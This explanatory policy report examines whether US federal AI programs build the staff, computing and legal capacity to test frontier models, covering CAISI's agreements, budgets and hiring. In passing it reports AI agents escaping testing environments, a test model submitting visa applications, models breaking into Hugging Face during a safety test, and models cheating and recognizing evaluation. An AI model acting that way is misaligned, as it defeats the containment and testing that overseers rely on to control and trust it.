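# Do Mission-Driven Federal AI Programs Build the Capacity to Oversee Frontier AI?

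## Federal AI programs and the bodies that test frontier models

United States government agencies use and fund artificial intelligence (AI) for purposes ranging from intelligence analysis to the approval of medical scanners. A much smaller group of federal staff studies whether the general-purpose models sold by a handful of companies could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Both groups need scientists, secure computers and people who can run sound tests. In 2026, the White House moved from a largely hands-off policy toward testing the most capable models before release, which made it a pressing question whether the agencies' own AI programs help the government oversee such models.

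### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest version of Anthropic's Claude. Because the technology keeps advancing, a model that led the field two years ago no longer qualifies.

A mission program is a federal AI effort that serves one agency's purpose. A large example is the Genesis Mission, through which the Energy Department wants to speed up scientific research. Such a program needs capacity, meaning the staff, methods, computing, access and legal or contractual power that let an agency do a job. Some of that capacity may also be usable on frontier models, and this report calls that part carry-over. For example, a national laboratory chemist who can tell whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work counts as carry-over if the laboratory can spare her and the developer gives her access to the model.

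Frontier oversight is the government's ability to learn what a frontier model can do, judge the risk and change what the developer does. In a pre-deployment evaluation, for example, government staff test a model before its release, and the developer then fixes the weaknesses they found. In the United States, those fixes still depend mostly on the developer's consent.

### Five mission programs

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office opened in 2022, when the Defense Department merged several of its data and AI units. It buys and builds AI tools for the armed forces and writes guidance on how to test them.

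The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects classified systems, so it employs people who know how attackers get into networks. In June 2026 President Donald Trump assigned its director to decide which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability and are therefore "covered frontier models".

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Energy Department and its national laboratories must use federal supercomputers and scientific data to build a "closed-loop" experimentation platform. In such a system, AI helps choose experiments and learns from the results. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* reports that fifteen agencies take part alongside companies and universities.

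The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies may sell them, and more than a thousand of the devices it has authorized contain AI. A typical one does a single job, such as flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan. The FDA has been judging individual AI products longer than any other agency, though these products are very different from frontier models.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, has tested other people's technology for decades. It has measured the error rates of face recognition software since 2000, largely because police and border agencies needed to know which products worked. NIST also houses the center that tests frontier models.

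### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

That center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023 after an executive order on AI. In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's website. The new name dropped the word "safety", and observers expected the center to shift toward speeding up AI. But it continued testing, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's post after four days in 2026, and Chris Fall replaced him.

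On May 5, 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, so it now had testing arrangements with five leading American developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. The center may test models before release and study them afterwards. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's dangerous knowledge if it refuses to answer. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

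Staff from other agencies can join these tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. This makes the taskforce the most direct way for a mission program's experts to get access to a frontier model. According to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That total includes tests done both before and after release, so it is unclear from the total how often the government tested a model before release.

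Less than a month later, on June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers volunteer covered frontier models for government review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and industry representatives argued that this would slow products down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a briefing for universities.

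In his next order, Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, Trump told executive agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he first ran a poll on Truth Social, his social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

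The order keeps the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley therefore described the order as changing the terminology but not the scope of federal law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

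The federal rebranding of AI as "superintelligence" (SI) can mislead readers of government documents. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but an agency's "SI system" may be a frontier model or a simple program that sorts forms. Agencies also use the terms inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments. When the Energy Department announced Genesis awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list still had "AI" in their names.

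CAISI, like other federal AI bodies, has changed its name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's pages keep the old initials on older work. Its duties match those that Lutnick set in 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 2026. It must coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and some of the testing. In late 2026 it asked for public comment on draft practices for measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability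 to do a harmful task compared with working without it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

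The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, and religious and public interest groups. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders do have powers in their own agencies. For example, Ferguson's FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

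The Force's main instrument is a voluntary one-page accord that Trump signed in late September with Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it carried no penalties and, at first, no dates.

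At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work relies heavily on the security agencies. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The President's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force had already encountered its first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. The Force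 did not consider new laws or rules at the meeting.

After a meeting with the Force, the six companies accepted a timetable, which the White House published on December 3. Stan (2026) sets it out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
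| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These are still pledges, and the last is only an aim. The companies' deadline for hiring an auditor is December 31, but they have agreed no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could therefore keep its pledge by signing a contract that day.

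How much the government learns from an audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It grades audits on four levels, from a time-limited audit of a system up to continuous verification that can withstand deception. It argues that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are standard in more established industries. Daws (2026) noted in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force may also let developers set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Private auditors and industry standards would move some of the testing out of government, but federal staff would still need enough skill to recognize a poor audit.

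### Two answers about mission programs

People who think mission programs help frontier oversight argue that testing frontier models requires expertise those programs already maintain. Testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon requires biologists, secure facilities and knowledge of past weapons work that is often classified. Testing its hacking ability requires people who understand real attacks on defended networks. In their view, a small center at NIST could never assemble all of this alone, and no government would build it just to test chatbots. The Energy Department's laboratories and the NSA keep such people year after year because their missions require it. CAISI's arrangements fit this argument, since the center leads only unclassified evaluations and invites evaluators from across government into its tests.

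Skeptics accept that the programs build expertise but doubt that it reaches the bodies that test frontier models. A specialist on a Genesis project works to that project's timetable and answers to the Energy Department, which runs the program to speed up science. An agency's classified methods may never reach the staff who negotiate with developers. FDA reviewers learn to judge a device with one stated use, which prepares them poorly to judge a model with millions of uses. Agencies also recruit from the same small pool, so each expert a mission program hires may be one fewer for the center that has the agreements with the companies. On this account, the programs keep skills in separate agencies, and their growth can weaken frontier oversight.

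The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to make CAISI evaluations mandatory before release. Under that proposal, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. Supporters of mission programs will see a reason to borrow experts from agencies that already have them, while critics will answer that those experts are the ones most likely to be busy when the deadline comes. With a 30-day review window, much of the disagreement is about how quickly an agency can lend its people and equipment, and who has the authority to ask for them.

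## What frontier oversight needs and how to tell whether a program supplies it

A 30-day review window leaves little time to find out who in the government can help. Frontier oversight consists of five jobs that each need a different kind of capacity, so a mission program can contribute a lot to one job and nothing to another.

| Job | What staff have to do | Capacity they need |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Obtain the model early, with reduced safeguards and enough use of it to test properly | Agreements or legal powers, secure handling of company secrets |
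| Building tests | Turn a danger, such as an attack on a power grid, into tasks that a model can attempt and someone can grade | Subject experts, machine learning engineers, information about real threats |
| Running tests | Try the model under many set-ups without letting it break out | Computing, engineers, isolated networks |
| Interpreting results | Decide whether a score reflects real ability and what harm could follow | Subject experts, intelligence about adversaries |
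| Acting on results | Press the developer for a fix, seek a delay, warn others or refuse to buy | Legal or contractual power, senior officials who understand the findings |

### From access to action

Developers still grant access voluntarily and decide how much to give. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and hit the developer's request limit before they finish. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers who need access from developers have to "stay on their good side". These complaints come mostly from private evaluators, but federal agencies have had trouble too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found in May 2026 that the Cybersecurity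 and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release. The agency's mission is to help defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, so expertise and an obvious need were not enough to get it access.

Building a test requires someone who knows what the dangerous task involves and an engineer who can turn that knowledge into problems for a model. This can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A federal agency that already had such information would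 save that money, if it were willing to risk exposing the flaws in a test.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Axios reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cyber tests that evaluators struggle to measure what they can do. IFP assumed that a good set of tests could run for many years before it needed major updates, which would free the engineers who built it for other work. That assumption already looks optimistic for cybersecurity. Other risks have no agreed testing method to update. The Institute for Security and Technology points to loss of control and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI.

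A model's test score depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that supplies tools and manages repeated attempts, so testers have to try many setups before they can say what the model does at its best. They also have to contain the model during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

Interpreting a test takes people who can read its record closely. IFP describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of the reasoning a model writes as it works, to check whether it solved a problem by trying every possible answer or failed because the question was faulty. Chan raised a harder problem, which is that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognize when they are being evaluated, so their behavior in a test may not predict their behavior outside it. Biologists and network specialists from mission agencies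 can help decide whether a model's answer would work in practice, but they may have no experience with a subject that behaves differently when observed.

Hiring more testers does not give an agency the power to act on what they find. CAISI can report a weakness, but it cannot order a developer to fix it. The officials who do have such powers often learn about a model late. After the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the White House hastily set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives into an impromptu meeting. IFP says a shortage of experts is the reason that briefings to policymakers are rare and tend to leave out important details. Legal powers also need definitions that officials can apply. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later the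 government had not settled which incidents count as "critical".

### What the work would cost

IFP's estimate is the most detailed public account of what CAISI would need. The center had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. IFP put the full annual cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, a salary of $195,200 plus benefits and other costs. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

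IFP estimated the cost of two larger versions of the center. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year and could run basic evaluations of the most serious risks, write baseline standards and do a little research on foreign AI. An "equipped" center would cost $84 million and could carry out every task that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. IFP divided the equipped center's work into four workstreams, which together would cost $52 million.

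| Workstream | Annual cost | Staff at $350,000 each | Oversight jobs it mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | Some of all five |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Building tests |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Running tests, interpreting results |
| Share findings, work with industry and shape international standards | $10.2 million | 29 | Getting findings to people who can act |
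| Total | $52.0 million | 149 | |

The staff numbers are calculated from IFP's figures and are valid only if the workstream costs are for personnel. IFP's appendix supports that reading, because it refers to "personnel costs for each category" and adds support staff, a 10% allowance for overhead, contracts and computing separately. Applying IFP's published rates for those additions to the $52 million gives a total of $74 million to $79 million, somewhat less than $84 million, so 149 is approximate. IFP also used one salary for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

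IFP wants a bigger center, so its numbers call for some caution, but it interviewed people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its staffing figures with those of the UK's AI Security Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with a similar annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, and it would need its own high-security computing facilities. IFP's $84 million includes only $5 million to $6 million for computing. This difference suggests that secure computing is one of the most valuable things a mission agency could share, because the center would otherwise have to build it or go without.

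Congress has so far considered much smaller sums. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's limited version, but prepared that request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

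An authorization only permits spending. Congress has to appropriate the money separately, and it had not done so for fiscal 2027 when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* appeared in November. The stopgap law that keeps agencies open expires on December 11, 2026. Such laws usually hold spending near the previous year's level, and the modernization loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the center may now have less than $15 million a year.

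Because CAISI is so small, it has good reason to draw on other agencies. IFP expects agencies such as the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help develop tests that require chemical, biological or nuclear expertise, which would let CAISI employ fewer people. But it regards temporary staff loans, and sales of CAISI's testing services to other agencies, as piecemeal measures that would not sustain even the limited center.

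### Why capacity does or does not carry over

A theory from business research helps explain why borrowing is difficult. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one psychology experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, firms that do their own research are better at using other people's, so research spending yields both new knowledge and the ability to learn from outsiders.

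Applied to government, the theory implies that CAISI needs some biologists of its own to make good use of a weapons laboratory's biologists. Otherwise nobody at CAISI can tell which of the laboratory's findings matter for a chatbot, or explain to the laboratory how chatbots fail. An agency's representative on the TRAINS Taskforce is much like what Cohen and Levinthal call a "gatekeeper", someone who carries knowledge between groups. They warn that a skilled gatekeeper is not enough if colleagues lack the background to use the information. When a technology changes quickly and unpredictably, they recommend exposing a broad range of staff to outside information, because one gatekeeper may not know who needs it.

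They also doubt that an organization can simply buy the ability. Much of the important knowledge concerns the organization's own routines and problems, and newcomers learn it only by working there. Research they cite found that new technical staff took considerable time to become part of a firm's work. A specialist who joins CAISI for one 30-day review may spend much of it learning how the center works, so repeated loans of the same person would be more useful.

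Cohen and Levinthal also warn of "lockout", in which an organization that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice the developments that would have persuaded it to start again. Meanwhile, catching up grows more expensive. An agency that uses AI only to sort forms could fall behind on frontier models in this way without realizing it.

Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies, which can usually order two departments to cooperate. Federal agencies face obstacles that shared background will not remove. The government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, it lacks usable arrangements for clearances and data sharing to bring these resources into model evaluations. The institute thinks solving these problems may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

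Whether mission programs build any useful background depends partly on who does the work. In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) searched public sources in 2019 for AI projects at 142 federal departments and agencies. They found 157 projects at 64 of them. Agency staff had built 84 of these projects (53%), although much of the literature concentrates on tools that agencies buy from contractors. They argue that in-house experts produce tools that fit an agency's law and purpose better, and can also evaluate what contractors supply. The Social Security Administration, for instance, spent years hiring lawyers with technical skills, who then helped develop software that checks draft disability decisions for errors.

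The ability to evaluate a supplier's product is close to what frontier oversight needs. But a tool built by agency staff can still be simple. Engstrom and colleagues rated only 12% of the projects as highly sophisticated, and for 61% the public documents didn't have enough detail to show exactly which methods the agency had used. Most of the projects used models trained on labeled examples to sort cases or predict a number, which is very different from testing a model that can write code and plan an attack. The study also left out 21 military and intelligence organizations, which probably have more of the relevant expertise than anyone else in government.

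Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Agencies compiled those lists themselves, so the total is not directly comparable with the 157 uses that researchers found earlier by searching the web. Many of the 2025 uses streamline office work, so the size of an agency's inventory is a poor guide to how many of its people could test a frontier model.

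In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom and colleagues suggest that agencies have staff decide a random sample of cases without the AI tool, then compare the results. This practice would carry over well to frontier oversight because uplift studies have the same design, comparing people who use a model with people who do not. An agency that regularly made such comparisons would already know much of what can go wrong with them.

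Expertise alone does not give an agency influence over what happens next. Carpenter (2020), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, examined how some federal agencies came to make their own policy between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Agriculture Department succeeded, but the Interior Department did not. Carpenter argues that middle-level officials in the successful agencies built a reputation among very different groups for providing a service that nobody else could, which made the agencies politically risky to ignore. An essay in American Affairs objects that this kind of autonomy is a test of an agency's capacity, not the source of it. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a study of Brazilian agencies published by Stanford's CDDRL, builds on political scientist Francis Fukuyama's related hypothesis that agencies without expertise and resources will struggle to use whatever independence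 they have.

Both accounts give reason to worry about CAISI. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. In November the center still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting to the White House may get findings to powerful people faster. But if Carpenter is right, an agency gains lasting influence when many groups can see for themselves that its work is good, and they can't easily judge research that isn't published.

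### Four questions to ask of each program

Four questions separate a mission program's general achievements from its contribution to frontier oversight.

1. Did staff or tools remain in government after the project ended or the contractor left?
2. Do they fit general-purpose models, or only the program's own kind of AI?
3. Can another agency use them, given the limits of law, classification and time?
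4. Would they have existed without the program?

Social Security's error-checking software shows that the answers can differ. The agency built it in-house, so it kept the tools and skilled people. But the software does one job on one kind of document, so the answer to the second question is no. The lawyers who can work with code might do better on that question, because comparing an AI system with a legal standard is a skill that applies to many systems. But nothing in the study suggests that Social Security could lend them out, and its own backlog would be a reason to refuse.

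The fourth question, whether the program added anything new, is the easiest to forget. The Energy Department's laboratories employed weapons scientists for decades before the Genesis Mission began. If CAISI borrows one of them, the laboratory deserves credit, but Genesis may have added nothing. A program does add capacity if it pays for a new secure computer or teaches a weapons chemist to test language models.

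### A worked example with invented numbers

The answers to these questions multiply, so moderately poor answers to all of them leave very little capacity. As a hypothetical example, suppose a program trains 100 people. If 60% of them still work in government and half of those have skills that suit frontier models, 30 remain. If their agencies can spare a quarter of the 30, CAISI gets the equivalent of 7.5 people.

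Those 7.5 people are about 5% of the 149 staff implied by IFP's four workstreams, so filling every position would take about 20 such programs. They look more useful compared with the center's actual budget of $15 million, which could pay for at most 43 staff. They would add about a sixth to that number and, at $350,000 each, would be worth about $2.6 million a year.

If agencies lent half of their suitable staff instead of a quarter, CAISI would get 15 people, as many as if the program had trained 200. An agreement between two agencies costs less than training another 100 people, although the lending agency would get less of its own work done. The fourth question is about how much of this the program caused. If a third of the original 7.5 people would have had the same skills and jobs anyway, the program added 5.

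Headcount understates the value of some specialists. An expert in nerve agents may be able to answer a question in an afternoon even if a much larger team of software engineers could not answer it. Headcount is also a poor measure of tools. Unlike a chemist, a set of tests can serve two agencies at once, and the agency that wrote the tests loses nothing by sharing them unless they are classified.

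## Technical staff: hiring, pay and departures

Specialists are harder to share than tests, so how much mission programs add to frontier oversight depends a great deal on how they enter government, what they do there and where they go afterwards.

### Ways into government

Most federal jobs belong to the competitive service, in which agencies rate and rank applicants and give veterans preference. That process takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies that want engineers sooner, or only temporarily, have four main alternatives.

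| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The agency skips ranking and veterans' preference for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates | CAISI's technical vacancies |
| Excepted service | The agency hires outside the competitive system under a special authority, such as Schedule A | US Tech Force fellows |
| Term appointment | The agency hires an expert for a fixed number of years | Program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, who usually stay three to five years |
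| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | A university, nonprofit or federally funded laboratory lends an employee, who later goes back | A stopgap that IFP suggests for CAISI |

CAISI used the first route in early 2026, when NIST advertised a job on the team that tests frontier models. Applicants needed a year of relevant technical experience and could not substitute a degree. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It could also require a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person advanced the public interest. A scientist with a secure post at another agency might reasonably hesitate to accept those terms.

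Security clearances can take longer than the hiring itself. LawAI estimates that an average new employee waits two to six months or more. If CAISI began recruiting on the day a developer handed over a model, the 30-day review would end long before the new tester could see anything classified. Interim clearances can save months, but LawAI found that agencies use them unevenly. These delays are a strong argument for borrowing staff from mission agencies, since people at the NSA or a weapons laboratory already hold clearances.

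### Pay

In December 2025, CAISI offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The top of that range was also the ceiling of the general federal pay scale in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal cap, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Based on CAISI's top salary, that is about $390,000 for a new PhD and close to $1 million or more for a senior researcher.

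IFP points out that NIST has special authorities for paying senior scientists above the ceiling. If CAISI used them widely, it could employ fewer people on its current budget. IFP's estimate of the full cost per employee, $350,000, is about 1.8 times the salary. With every technical employee paid twice the ceiling, CAISI's $15 million would cover 21 of them if benefits and overhead doubled along with salary, or 27 if they stayed the same, compared with at most 43 today.

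FAS notes that many leading industry researchers have sought university posts for the research freedom, despite drastically lower salaries. It expects that the chance to publish would attract similar people to a government laboratory. CAISI is now badly placed to offer that chance because, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

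FAS wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research and development center. These centers are run for the government by outside organizations and can recruit more like companies. The Energy and Defense departments already use more than two dozen of them, while Commerce has one, the fourth smallest. Mission agencies therefore have a recruiting advantage over CAISI that comes from their legal structure, not from their AI programs. Commerce could not copy it quickly, since recent centers took about 18 months to set up.

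Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testers are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". DARPA works roughly this way. Short tours suit people who would never take a permanent government job, but a tester who spends six months of a one-year tour waiting for a clearance can do classified work for only the other six.

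### The hiring push of 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 started what officials called the AI talent surge. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI and "AI-enabling" jobs and expected to hire 94 more by summer, for a total of about 244, according to FEDmanager's *“Unprecedented” Interest in Federal AI Jobs*. In July the White House counted just over 200, as Federal News Network reported in *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In November the Office of Personnel Management announced that the surge had brought in more than 250 "AI practitioners" in its first year (OPM, 2024).

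Hiring slowed from about 30 people a month in the first five months to about 14 a month in the next seven, if those counts measure the same thing. They may not, because the early figures cover people hired and OPM's figure covers people who had started work. In April 2024, Nextgov's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* reported a target of more than 500 further hires in fiscal 2025, while Federal News Network reported a target of 500 in total by the end of that fiscal year. Biden left office eight months before that deadline.

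The surge drew thousands of applicants, according to *The AI Talent Surge* (2024), a progress report by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which ran the effort. The report also noted that companies were cutting staff with trust and safety expertise, which gave agencies a chance to hire them.

In September 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the order's staffing tasks with what each responsible agency had done. OPM had reviewed its hiring flexibilities, considered excepted service appointments, coordinated a hiring action across agencies and issued guidance on pay. White House offices had chosen which mission areas and types of talent to prioritize. These steps are useful, but an agency could complete all of them without hiring anyone who can test a frontier model.

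### The losses of 2025

In February 2025, the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government. These employees are in their first year or two in a job and have much weaker protection against dismissal than their colleagues. The talent surge had been running for little more than a year, so most of the specialists it brought in were at risk of dismissal.

The Food and Drug Administration dismissed reviewers of AI and digital health devices that month, and within days it asked some of its device reviewers to come back. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lost senior leaders and technical staff during 2025, the same year the department cut its independent weapons-testing office.

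The General Services Administration, which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other agencies, closed its 18F unit in March 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). 18F's engineers built software for whichever agency needed them. They did not test frontier models, but the unit had solved a problem that still hampers CAISI, which is how to share one team of experts among many agencies without permanent transfers.

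The next round of cuts came in October 2025. The Office of Management and Budget counted about 600 layoffs at the Commerce Department, while a department official put the number nearer 440 and could not explain the difference. Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) reports that fewer than 40 of the layoffs were at NIST and that a judge temporarily blocked the firings.

OPM's figure of 250 covers arrivals but not how many of those people were still in government a year later, which matters more for carry-over.

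### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration started its own recruiting program, the US Tech Force, on December 15, 2025. It offers fellowships of one or two years, mostly to people early in their careers, and experienced engineering managers from private companies lead the fellows. LawAI reports a goal of about 1,000 fellows a year, four times as many as the talent surge hired in its first year. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency hires and pays its own fellows. ClearanceJobs' *200k salaries and national impact* (2026) advertises salaries of up to about $200,000, which is high by federal standards.

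Hiring has run well behind the plan, which called for a full first cohort by September 2026. In May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June. On November 17, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said "just about 500" engineers were working at agencies, half the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). He said the program was "going really well", and OPM maintains that it will reach the goal.

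Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that agencies take a long time to bring on new hires even after OPM has found them. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on administrative leave over the post. CAISI's direct-hire vacancies are exempt from veterans' preference, so CAISI may have had an easier legal route to hiring than the much larger program.

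Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the voluntary review of frontier models and expanded the Tech Force. It gave OPM 60 days, until August 1, to widen the program's routes for hiring and placing cybersecurity specialists. That instruction is in the section on defending government and private computer systems. The section on frontier models gives several agencies new testing work but has no hiring provision.

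At the end of June the Pentagon launched War Force, which Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*, describes as part of the Tech Force. It will recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Kupor has said more department-specific recruiting tracks will come.

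CAISI is no longer hiring for any of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on September 30, 2026. The teams include cyber, chemistry and biology, and frontier assessment. University researchers can still apply to one team through a National Academies fellowship program, which has rounds in February and August.

### What the work teaches

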